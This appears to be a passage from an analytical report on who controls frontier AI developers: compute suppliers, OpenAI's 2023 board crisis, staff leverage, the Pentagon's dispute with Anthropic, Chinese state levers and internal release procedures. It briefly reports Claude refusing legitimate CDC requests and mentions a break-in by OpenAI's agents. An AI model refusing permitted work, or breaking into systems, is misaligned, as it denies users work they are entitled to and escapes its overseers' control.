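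The same reasoning gives different results for the other suppliers. Anthropic could seriously damage some of the smaller ones. Its contract with the data-centre company Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue per year, and its contract with Akamai, which runs cloud and internet-delivery services, is worth 39% of Akamai's. Broadcom will also come to rely heavily on Anthropic. James reports in Tom's Hardware that analysts at the bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027. That would be more than a third of the roughly $115 billion in AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its 2027 financial year.

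Amazon gets only about 1.5% of its revenue from its contract with Anthropic, but it valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Amazon could easily afford to lose Anthropic as a customer, but cutting off Anthropic's compute would badly damage one of Amazon's most valuable investments.

### OpenAI and Google

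OpenAI has moved from one compute supplier to several since Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI has committed to use six gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026, and plans to use Amazon's Trainium chips. In principle, this should reduce its dependence on any one cloud provider.

Using several clouds protects a developer less, however, if they all run the same chips. James reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both draw heavily on Nvidia chips through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer that rents Nvidia chips from three clouds can survive a dispute with one of them, but a shortage at Nvidia would affect all three. OpenAI's purchases from AMD therefore protect it more than another Nvidia-based cloud would. Anthropic may be better protected at the chip level, because it already runs its models on chips from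 Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years developing software to distribute its work among these chips.

Google depends least on other companies for compute, since it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and owns its own cloud. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Together they had as much computing power as two million Nvidia H100 chips, and Broadcom had shipped half that computing power in the previous quarter. But Google still needs Broadcom and a manufacturer to make the TPUs, and it rents capacity from SpaceX.

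Google has more protection in its chip rental from SpaceX than its size alone would give it. Late delivery or an early end to the contract would matter less to Google because it has its own machines to fall back on. From 2027, it can also leave on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX missed a delivery date in September, Google could cancel or accept fewer chips at a lower fee. This clause makes late delivery costly for SpaceX, which a long notice period would not do.

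### Cutting supply and steering research

No supplier is publicly known to have switched off a frontier developer's compute. The nearest example is Microsoft's former hold over OpenAI's compute, which limited OpenAI's business but left it free to choose its own research.

Steering research is much harder than stopping it. To steer it, a supplier would have to know what the developer was working on, tell it what to do differently, and check that it had complied. A cloud owner can see how many chips a customer uses and when. This may reveal that a large training run has begun, but it reveals little about whether the researchers are making the model safer or more dangerous. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the supplier could have the right to stop a project without knowing enough to direct it.

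Threatening to withdraw compute is also a crude way to influence research. Withdrawal would disrupt safety testing and customer service along with whatever the supplier disliked, and the threat would prompt the developer to look for another supplier even if it gave in. A supplier might make such a threat once, over something very important to it, but could hardly manage a research programme that way.

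Suppliers can influence research more gently through the machines they offer. If a cloud owner has plenty of chips suited to running models but few large clusters for training, its customers will find it easier to serve existing models than to train new ones. A developer may also design its next model to run well on the chips it can get. This can happen without the supplier intending it, and an outsider would struggle to tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary shortage. If SpaceX gave the next batch of chips at Colossus II to Grok 5, it would slow a rival's work and speed up its own, and it could truthfully say that it was short of chips.

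## How much depends on a few people and on the staff?

A cloud company can stop a developer's work by cutting off access to its computers, and the developer's own staff can stop it by resigning. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed.

### Five days at OpenAI

At the start of that month, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six members. Three of them ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent. A majority of the board could legally dismiss Altman without asking investors or staff, and Sutskever gave the independent directors the fourth vote they needed. The CMA later set out most of what followed:

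- *November 17.* The board dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman as directors. It gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice.
- *November 19.* Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab.
- *November 20.* OpenAI's staff published a petition threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Press reports put the signatures at more than 700, out of about 770 employees.
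- *November 21.* At 6:31 in the morning, Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come. At 10:03 that evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it.

The board kept its legal power throughout. Neither the staff nor Microsoft could reinstate Altman without the directors' agreement. In return, Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

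The CMA thought Microsoft influenced these events but didn't drive them, for several reasons. The dismissal had nothing to do with the partnership, and Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors afterwards. It dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, and it gave its views on the new board through Altman. OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. But the CMA also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Microsoft had offered the staff who revolted another place to work.

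### What Musk's lawsuit added

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, later sued the company, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business behind his back. He wanted up to $150 billion for the nonprofit. According to Ruwitch (2026), he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. A judge could therefore have removed Altman, which the board had failed to do in 2023.

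Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial. The nine-member advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Fortune (2026). Because the jury did not reject his argument on its merits, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out, the verdict does not settle who controlled OpenAI.

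The evidence is more useful than the verdict. Some of it came from Brockman, including the work journals that SFist (2026) lists among the embarrassing disclosures. The most revealing testimony about November 2023 is Sutskever's sworn deposition from October 2025. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not on the board. Sutskever also testified that after the dismissal the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which he opposed.

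The testimony shows that informal influence affected the dismissal as well as the reversal. Four directors had the votes, but much of their information came from Sutskever, who was one of the four, and Murati, an executive who had no vote. Both then signed the petition to bring Altman back. Sutskever was describing a bitter dispute almost two years later, so his account of people's motives should be treated with some caution. His admission that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way is easier to believe, because it doesn't flatter him.

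### A test for informal influence

Informal influence is power over a decision that rests on no legal right. It leaves no entry in a charter or a share register, so an investigator has to infer it from events. Four questions help, and the record of November 2023 answers the first three well:

| Question | OpenAI's staff | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision change? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the pressure come first? | Yes, by more than a day | Yes, by about 46 hours |
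| Through what channel? | A public petition to the board | Job offers, and talks with Altman and his colleagues |
| Would the decision have changed anyway? | Probably not | Uncertain |

The timing is the best evidence on the last question. On November 19 the board refused to take Altman back, although investors were already pressing it to. Two days later it agreed. The petition and Microsoft's job offers both came in between, so at least one of them probably changed the board's mind.

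It is much harder to say whether the employees' petition or Microsoft's offer was decisive, because either might have failed alone. Microsoft offered to match the employees' pay, and it had the chips and the licence to OpenAI's technology that they would need to carry on working. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to look for jobs separately, and many would surely have stayed. If there had been no petition, Microsoft would have gained only Altman and a few colleagues, and the board might have accepted that loss.

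The number of signatures also probably overstates how many employees would have moved to Microsoft. Once most colleagues had signed and Altman's return seemed likely, an employee who refused risked falling out of favor with the next chief executive. The directors could not tell how many signers would not have moved, and they had little time to find out.

The test starts from a decision that changed, so it misses cases where pressure stops a board from making a decision at all. Any director who now thinks about dismissing a popular chief executive knows what happened at OpenAI. If she keeps quiet for that reason, the staff have influenced her without writing a letter, and an investigator looking for a reversed decision will not find one.

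### Removing one person

Key-person risk is the degree to which an organisation's decisions or survival depend on particular individuals. Nvidia's board apparently thought it high when it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, less than two weeks after he resigned. One way to examine the risk is to suppose a particular person leaves tomorrow and ask which decisions would stall, who would inherit the person's votes, and who else would leave.

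If Dario Amodei left Anthropic, other executives could keep training runs and releases going for a while, but someone would need to settle disputes between them. The board would choose his successor, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Some of his powers belong to his office and would pass to his successor automatically. The tie-breaking vote that the chief executive had on the board before the stock market listing was a power of this kind. Other powers may belong to him personally. Rijo found that the proxies through which Amodei votes two charities' shares are irrevocable, so it matters a good deal whether they would pass to the next chief executive or stay with him.

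Amodei's share of the founders' power is harder to trace. The seven co-founders jointly direct the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that each may name successors in a ranked, confidential list. If Amodei left, outsiders might therefore not know who had replaced him in the founders' company, or whether anyone had. If no one replaced him, the six remaining founders could tie.

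More departures would concentrate the founders' power before ending it. If only three founders remained, with no successors, and they decided by majority, two people could direct more than half of the general vote. If one of the three then left, the Class F share would lapse after 90 days, and ordinary shareholders would control that vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would still elect only a majority of the board, but the founders could no longer use their share to help employees overrule the trust.

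Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group, and Amodei's sister Daniela is a founder and the company's president. If he left over a dispute, several of the other founders might well follow, and the Class F share could be at risk within months. They would have much less reason to go if he left because of illness, so the exercise should specify why the person leaves.

Ben Mann's case shows why titles are a poor guide to voting power. He has been at Anthropic since it began, co-leads its experimental Labs team, and often appears in public as a co-founder. But according to the prospectus, he is not a member of the founders' company and will not help decide how it votes. If Mann left, Anthropic would lose his technical work and anyone who followed him, but none of the 50.1% would change hands.

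Musk's position is different because he has power over several developers. Dismissing him as chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI, would not take away his extra votes, since they come with his shares. SpaceX's charter determines whether those votes would survive his death or a sale of the shares. At many companies, shares with extra votes become ordinary shares when someone else acquires them.

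His departure could also affect companies he doesn't run. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google while training its own Grok models, and a new chief executive might give those two companies more chips or fewer. Because xAI is now part of SpaceX, a dispute over rockets could also lead to the removal of the person who directs its AI work.

Musk has already left one developer, OpenAI. The company lost a major funder after he gave up his board seat in 2018. It found another in Microsoft the following year, but came to depend on Microsoft instead.

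### Why the 2023 revolt worked so quickly

Staff have power of their own because a developer can't replace hundreds of specialists in a week. They have used that power less effectively since 2023. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Mann, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

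Resignations followed. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

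The clearest candidate for a decision that these protests may have changed is Anthropic's on embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company. Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus as accepting them even if no other developer does. Anthropic will take the other steps towards pacing only if the whole industry does. The timing fits, since the letter came three months before the prospectus. But the signatories had addressed the government, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, so he may have wanted the inspectors anyway. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July had also given every developer a reason to look more careful. The evidence for the letter's influence is weak on the fourth question of the test.

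The evidence that the resignations changed decisions is weaker still. Coxon drew public attention to the danger, which may affect legislation, but no public record links his departure or Robinson's to a cancelled training run or a delayed release. OpenAI's promise of stronger controls is too vague to count as a changed decision.

The 2023 petition worked within two days because the staff wanted one specific thing that a handful of directors could grant that evening, and because nearly the whole company threatened to leave together for a named employer that was ready to take them. The signatories of 2026, by contrast, worked for different companies, asked for a policy that no single employer could deliver, and did not threaten to stop work. Someone who resigns alone can no longer threaten to leave, and the employer has to fill only one post.

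In 2023, OpenAI's staff also had most of their managers on their side. Executives helped organise the petition to restore their boss. The episode therefore shows that employees and executives together can defeat a board. It is much weaker evidence that employees can defeat their executives, which a safety revolt would usually require.

Staff can sometimes change a company's decisions. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Like OpenAI's staff, they opposed a single decision that their employer could reverse. But Maven was a small part of Google's business, and a frontier developer would lose much more by giving up its next model.

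### What ties employees to management

A threat to resign is more or less believable depending partly on how much money the employee would lose by leaving. AI developers pay their staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests over several years, meaning that employees earn it in stages and lose the unvested part if they leave. A researcher two years into a four-year grant might give up half of it by resigning in protest.

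Equity can also push staff towards a revolt. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt. Many employees no doubt trusted Altman, but they also stood to lose a great deal of money if he didn't return. We can't tell from the petition which mattered more.

Some companies have used equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing even their vested equity. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Until then, anyone who resigned over safety might have had to choose between speaking about it and keeping that equity.

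California refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, so they are less of an obstacle for staff in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. British law allows more of them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some of its UK staff. Employees under such terms could still resign together, but another developer could not promise them immediate work, the way Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

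Rijo found in the exhibits to the prospectus that Anthropic employees lose their Class E stock, which carries votes on "certain limited matters", if they join a competitor. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, so these votes could decide a serious dispute. If employees threatened to leave together for another developer, as in the revolt of 2023, carrying out the threat would mean giving up their say over the trust.

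The stock market listing has the opposite effect. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, which gives management some hold even over vested equity. Anthropic's employees can sell theirs on the market once any restrictions on early sales end. Those who have already become rich can then afford to resign, whether on principle or for any other reason.

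## How can governments steer a developer they do not own?

A government can steer a developer by legal command or by pressure. A command rests on a law that lets officials forbid or require something, and courts will enforce it. Pressure can work without an order, and sometimes without a request, because it depends on what the company expects officials to do later, such as cancel a contract, open an investigation or approve a licence.

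The US government can use several legal powers to steer AI developers. It can impose export controls, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026. Procurement law lets agencies exclude a supplier from government contracts. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before any others. Officials can also pressure a developer by threatening to use these powers. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with two of them in a single meeting.

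### What the Pentagon wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The agency that checks contractors for foreign influence had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for the military banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a person making the decision.

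The fullest account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include such a term. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

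On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too valuable to lose. It is also far from clear that the Act would have worked, because the power to have government orders filled first may not include the power to change the terms of sale.

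Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by then, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws.

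OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) recounts. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff that the press later obtained.

### Who controlled the military's copy of Claude?

Anthropic had very little power to veto military operations, although Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The two bans were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see whether the military kept them. It could have gone to court or withheld its next model, but neither would have stopped an operation in progress.

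Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who led the negotiations, at first warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. The Pentagon's lawyers later abandoned that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but government lawyers told the court in July that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like a piece of hardware. This is partly true, but it applies equally to every other supplier's models.

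Michael's best evidence was a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander might reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument more generally for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military can't be sure what it can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

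That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could do so. The lawsuits were about the steps it took beyond that.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one for each law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against nearly all of them on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the law they cited. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system.

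To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway. Several facts counted against it:

- The Pentagon had worked with the two bans in place for two years without calling them a security risk.
- Michael's memo said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
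- The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Motives are usually hard to prove, but the officials behind the Pentagon's blacklist of Anthropic had written theirs down. A judge struck down the blacklist as illegal retaliation, and the government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

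The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. On September 25 the court upheld that designation 2–1, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought it reasonable to exclude a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

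This worry has some support. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. A model's built-in limits can therefore obstruct a government user without any action by the company. But Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a different version.

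The two rulings may be compatible on the wording of the two laws, but they are much harder to reconcile on motive, because the courts gave opposite answers about whether the government was punishing speech in the same dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. He notes that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

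### Did the pressure reach training or release?

The pressure affected sales. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's post. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

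Nothing in the court record shows that Anthropic changed a training run or held back a model because of the dispute. The Pentagon wasn't asking it to, so this doesn't prove that pressure couldn't have that effect. The June export order did make Anthropic withdraw two models, but that was a direct command about who could have access.

Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic could also have affected training, through the company's suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military, and SpaceX launches its satellites. If the Pentagon had enforced the ban as he wrote it, each would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its compute. Lin held that the law gave him no such power. SpaceX began supplying Anthropic in May, several weeks after her first order.

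This was probably the most important limit either court set. It supports the view that courts restrain governments, but the protection was slow and incomplete. Agencies cut Anthropic off within hours, while the first court order took four weeks. The surviving designation is also still harming Anthropic. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that at the end of July the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's technology from its networks. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Doing so would go further than the designation requires.

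The market limited the damage. Government lawyers cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as evidence that the label had done it little harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures before her. She was right about those measures, but the second designation stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic still completed a record share sale in November. A company of Anthropic's size can survive losing even a very large customer. A smaller developer that relied on defence work might have given in.

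Both the Pentagon and Anthropic got help from others in the industry. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal showed that this was true of at least one. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations. These supporters had their own interests to protect. In its rehearing request, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes any US company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

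Congress may settle whether the government can label a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. A defence bill for next year would forbid it, according to a July courtroom report, *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026). Even if the bill passed, the Pentagon could still take its business to another company.

The government also needed Anthropic. Hegseth himself praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". In April, weeks after Trump said the government would never do business with the company again, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

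### Huang's return to Nvidia

Most frontier developers depend on Nvidia's chips, so who runs Nvidia matters beyond the company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him on November 23, less than two weeks after he left. NPR reported that the board cited input from the US government in saying his return posed no national security risk, and that President Trump claimed credit for the reinstatement.

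These facts show that the board formally made the decision after the government told it something relevant, but they don't show that anyone in government asked for Huang back or that the board would otherwise have kept him out. The directors may have wanted him back all along and needed only an assurance about security. In that case the government removed an obstacle, which is influence, but much less than choosing the chief executive.

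Trump's claim is weak evidence, because a president gains by appearing to have rescued the leader of a famous company. The board has the opposite incentive, because its directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and would not want to say that they had followed a politician's wishes.

Dates and documents could settle the matter by showing who made the first contact, whether the directors had begun to look for a permanent successor, and whether any official mentioned export licences. Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell its most advanced chips in China, so the directors could have felt pressure even if nobody threatened them. The public record shows that the decision changed, which answers only the first of the four questions in the test for informal influence.

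Branches of government can also disagree, so Congress may still investigate a company that pleases the president. At a Senate hearing on December 3, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, as Newsweek reported, but senators signalled that they would keep investigating.

### The Chinese state's levers

China's government can influence companies in some ways that the US government cannot. One is the special management share, a small stake (often 1%) that gives a state-backed investor a board seat or a say over certain decisions. In 2021 Reuters reported that a state-backed company had bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors. If the three vote independently and the majority decides, that 1% stake carries a third of the board's voting power. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that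 a state fund had taken a similar stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries.

ByteDance and Alibaba both develop leading AI models, Doubao and Qwen, but the state's known stakes are in businesses that publish news and video. TikTok, ByteDance's international app, has said that Chinese law required the ByteDance stake for news licences. These stakes are good evidence of state influence over content, but poor evidence that officials decide how either company trains its models.

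Communist Party committees are far more common. The Party's constitution requires an organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses and decides major issues. In a private company, its official role is narrower and includes carrying out Party policy and making sure the firm obeys the law. A committee can also tell officials what managers are planning and managers what officials would like. So the existence of a committee doesn't show who makes the decisions at a private developer.

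Governments can also put pressure on a developer's staff by limiting their travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of DeepSeek, the developer of the R1 model, had to hand in their passports. Such limits make it harder for staff to join a foreign rival, which weakens the threat to leave that OpenAI's employees used effectively in 2023.

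The Chinese state can also control releases directly. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before they offer most chatbots to the Chinese public, which gives regulators a veto. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

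The draft would require state consent for some transfers of model weights. It leaves so much room for open models and online services that it looks designed to keep Chinese AI popular abroad as well as to control it. A government that wants foreign customers to build on Chinese models has to consider that they can choose other suppliers.

Hardware can also limit how far a state can steer a developer. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After persistent technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only for running the model. The release slipped by months. This is the most specific public evidence of a government influencing how a frontier developer trains its models.

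### Compliance or agreement?

A company that does what a government wants may be giving in, or it may have wanted the same thing. The difference matters to anyone trying to predict what it will do next, since a company that merely complied may stop when officials lose interest. Four kinds of evidence help to tell them apart:

| Evidence | Points to compliance | Points to agreement |
|---|---|---|
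| What the company planned before the pressure | Something else | The same thing |
| How much it does | The minimum, often in return for something | More than officials asked |
| What it does where the pressure doesn't apply | Keeps its old practice | Does the same everywhere |
| What it does once the pressure ends | Goes back | Carries on |

NASA is an example of the last row. It cut off at least some access to Claude after Trump's post. In April, after Lin had suspended the ban, news reports said that NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. NASA had probably complied with the ban without agreeing that Anthropic was a danger, although Mythos was a much stronger model and might have changed officials' minds. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips looks similar, but DeepSeek could have returned because Huawei's chips failed, even if it had been keen to try them.

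Alibaba shows why the first row matters. It kept the weights of its largest Qwen models private in 2025, a year before China drafted its export controls, so keeping the next one private would not by itself be evidence that it is obeying the government.

The third row gives some evidence about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic kept its usual restrictions for commercial customers while offering the Pentagon much looser terms, so it probably still believed in them. It may have been conceding to an important buyer, or it may have thought that a government could properly do things that a private customer should not. Its refusal to drop the last two bans is easier to interpret, because it risked losing billions of dollars by keeping them.

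OpenAI's deal is the hardest to classify. Companies rarely negotiate a defence contract in an afternoon, so OpenAI was presumably willing to deal with the Pentagon before Trump's post. But Hegseth had issued his ultimatum three days before the post, and OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. The drafts of its contract would show which terms it asked for and which it gave up.

Public statements help least, because a company under pressure has good reason to sound enthusiastic whether or not its leaders mean it. In April 2018 Chinese regulators shut down Neihan Duanzi, ByteDance's popular joke-sharing app. The next day the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in an open letter, said that the app had been out of step with socialist core values, and promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company.

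Private records are much more useful, but outsiders seldom see them. The emails between Amodei and Michael became evidence only because Anthropic sued. If it had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, the public would have seen only a new contract and perhaps a friendly joint announcement.

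## Who can start a training run, release a model or copy its weights?

Developers publish procedures for their riskiest decisions, but not the minutes, messages and logs that would show who actually makes those decisions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's procedures are among the most detailed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks and who decides what to do about them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and *Frontier Governance Framework* cover similar topics. OpenAI wrote the second to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

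Both companies explain who approves a decision much more fully than who proposes it or whose account is used to carry it out, so the entries below on proposals and technical permissions are informed guesses.

| | Large training run | Release | Copying weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it | Research leaders | Research and product teams | Teams that run the computers or manage partnerships |
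| Who approves it | Anthropic: its Responsible Scaling Officer, for "relevant" decisions. OpenAI: not stated | Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI: the chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI: more than one person. Anthropic: the same, under plans from 2024 |
| Who has the technical permission | Engineers who allocate the chips | Engineers who run the API, and staff at partner clouds | Anyone whose account can reach the files, and some software |
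| Who could bypass the usual checks | Staff with chips of their own to use, for small runs | OpenAI's chief executive, who can decide without the safety group | Insiders who get round the access controls |

### Training runs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a rule for how large a training run must be before an executive has to approve it. OpenAI's procedure applies mainly to models it plans to release and to AI agents that go well beyond earlier ones. It requires safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability, the level at which a model creates a new kind of severe danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its scaling policy, approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy doesn't define "relevant".

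An engineer could hardly start a frontier-scale run in secret, because it would occupy for months chips that colleagues wanted to use. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small amount of data, takes far less compute but can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. A rule that covered only the largest runs would not cover fine-tuning. Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything" in its AI development by keeping logs of all critical work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

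### Releases

At OpenAI, staff compile a model's test results for the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. OpenAI says its leaders can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leaders choose the group's chair and appoint its members for one-year terms. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

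Advisory group members who need the chief executive's approval to keep their seats may hesitate to oppose him. The board, unlike the group, can reverse his decision. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the terms of the 2025 restructuring also let it halt a release.

In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, whose job was to anticipate catastrophic risks, and divided its duties among other groups, Calcalist reported. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said this would bring safety closer to research and model development. He may be right, since researchers might act sooner on advice from people they work with every day. But the change makes responsibility harder to trace. In May, OpenAI had listed a Head of Preparedness among the officers who could propose changes to its newer framework, and an examiner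 would now have to ask who does that job.

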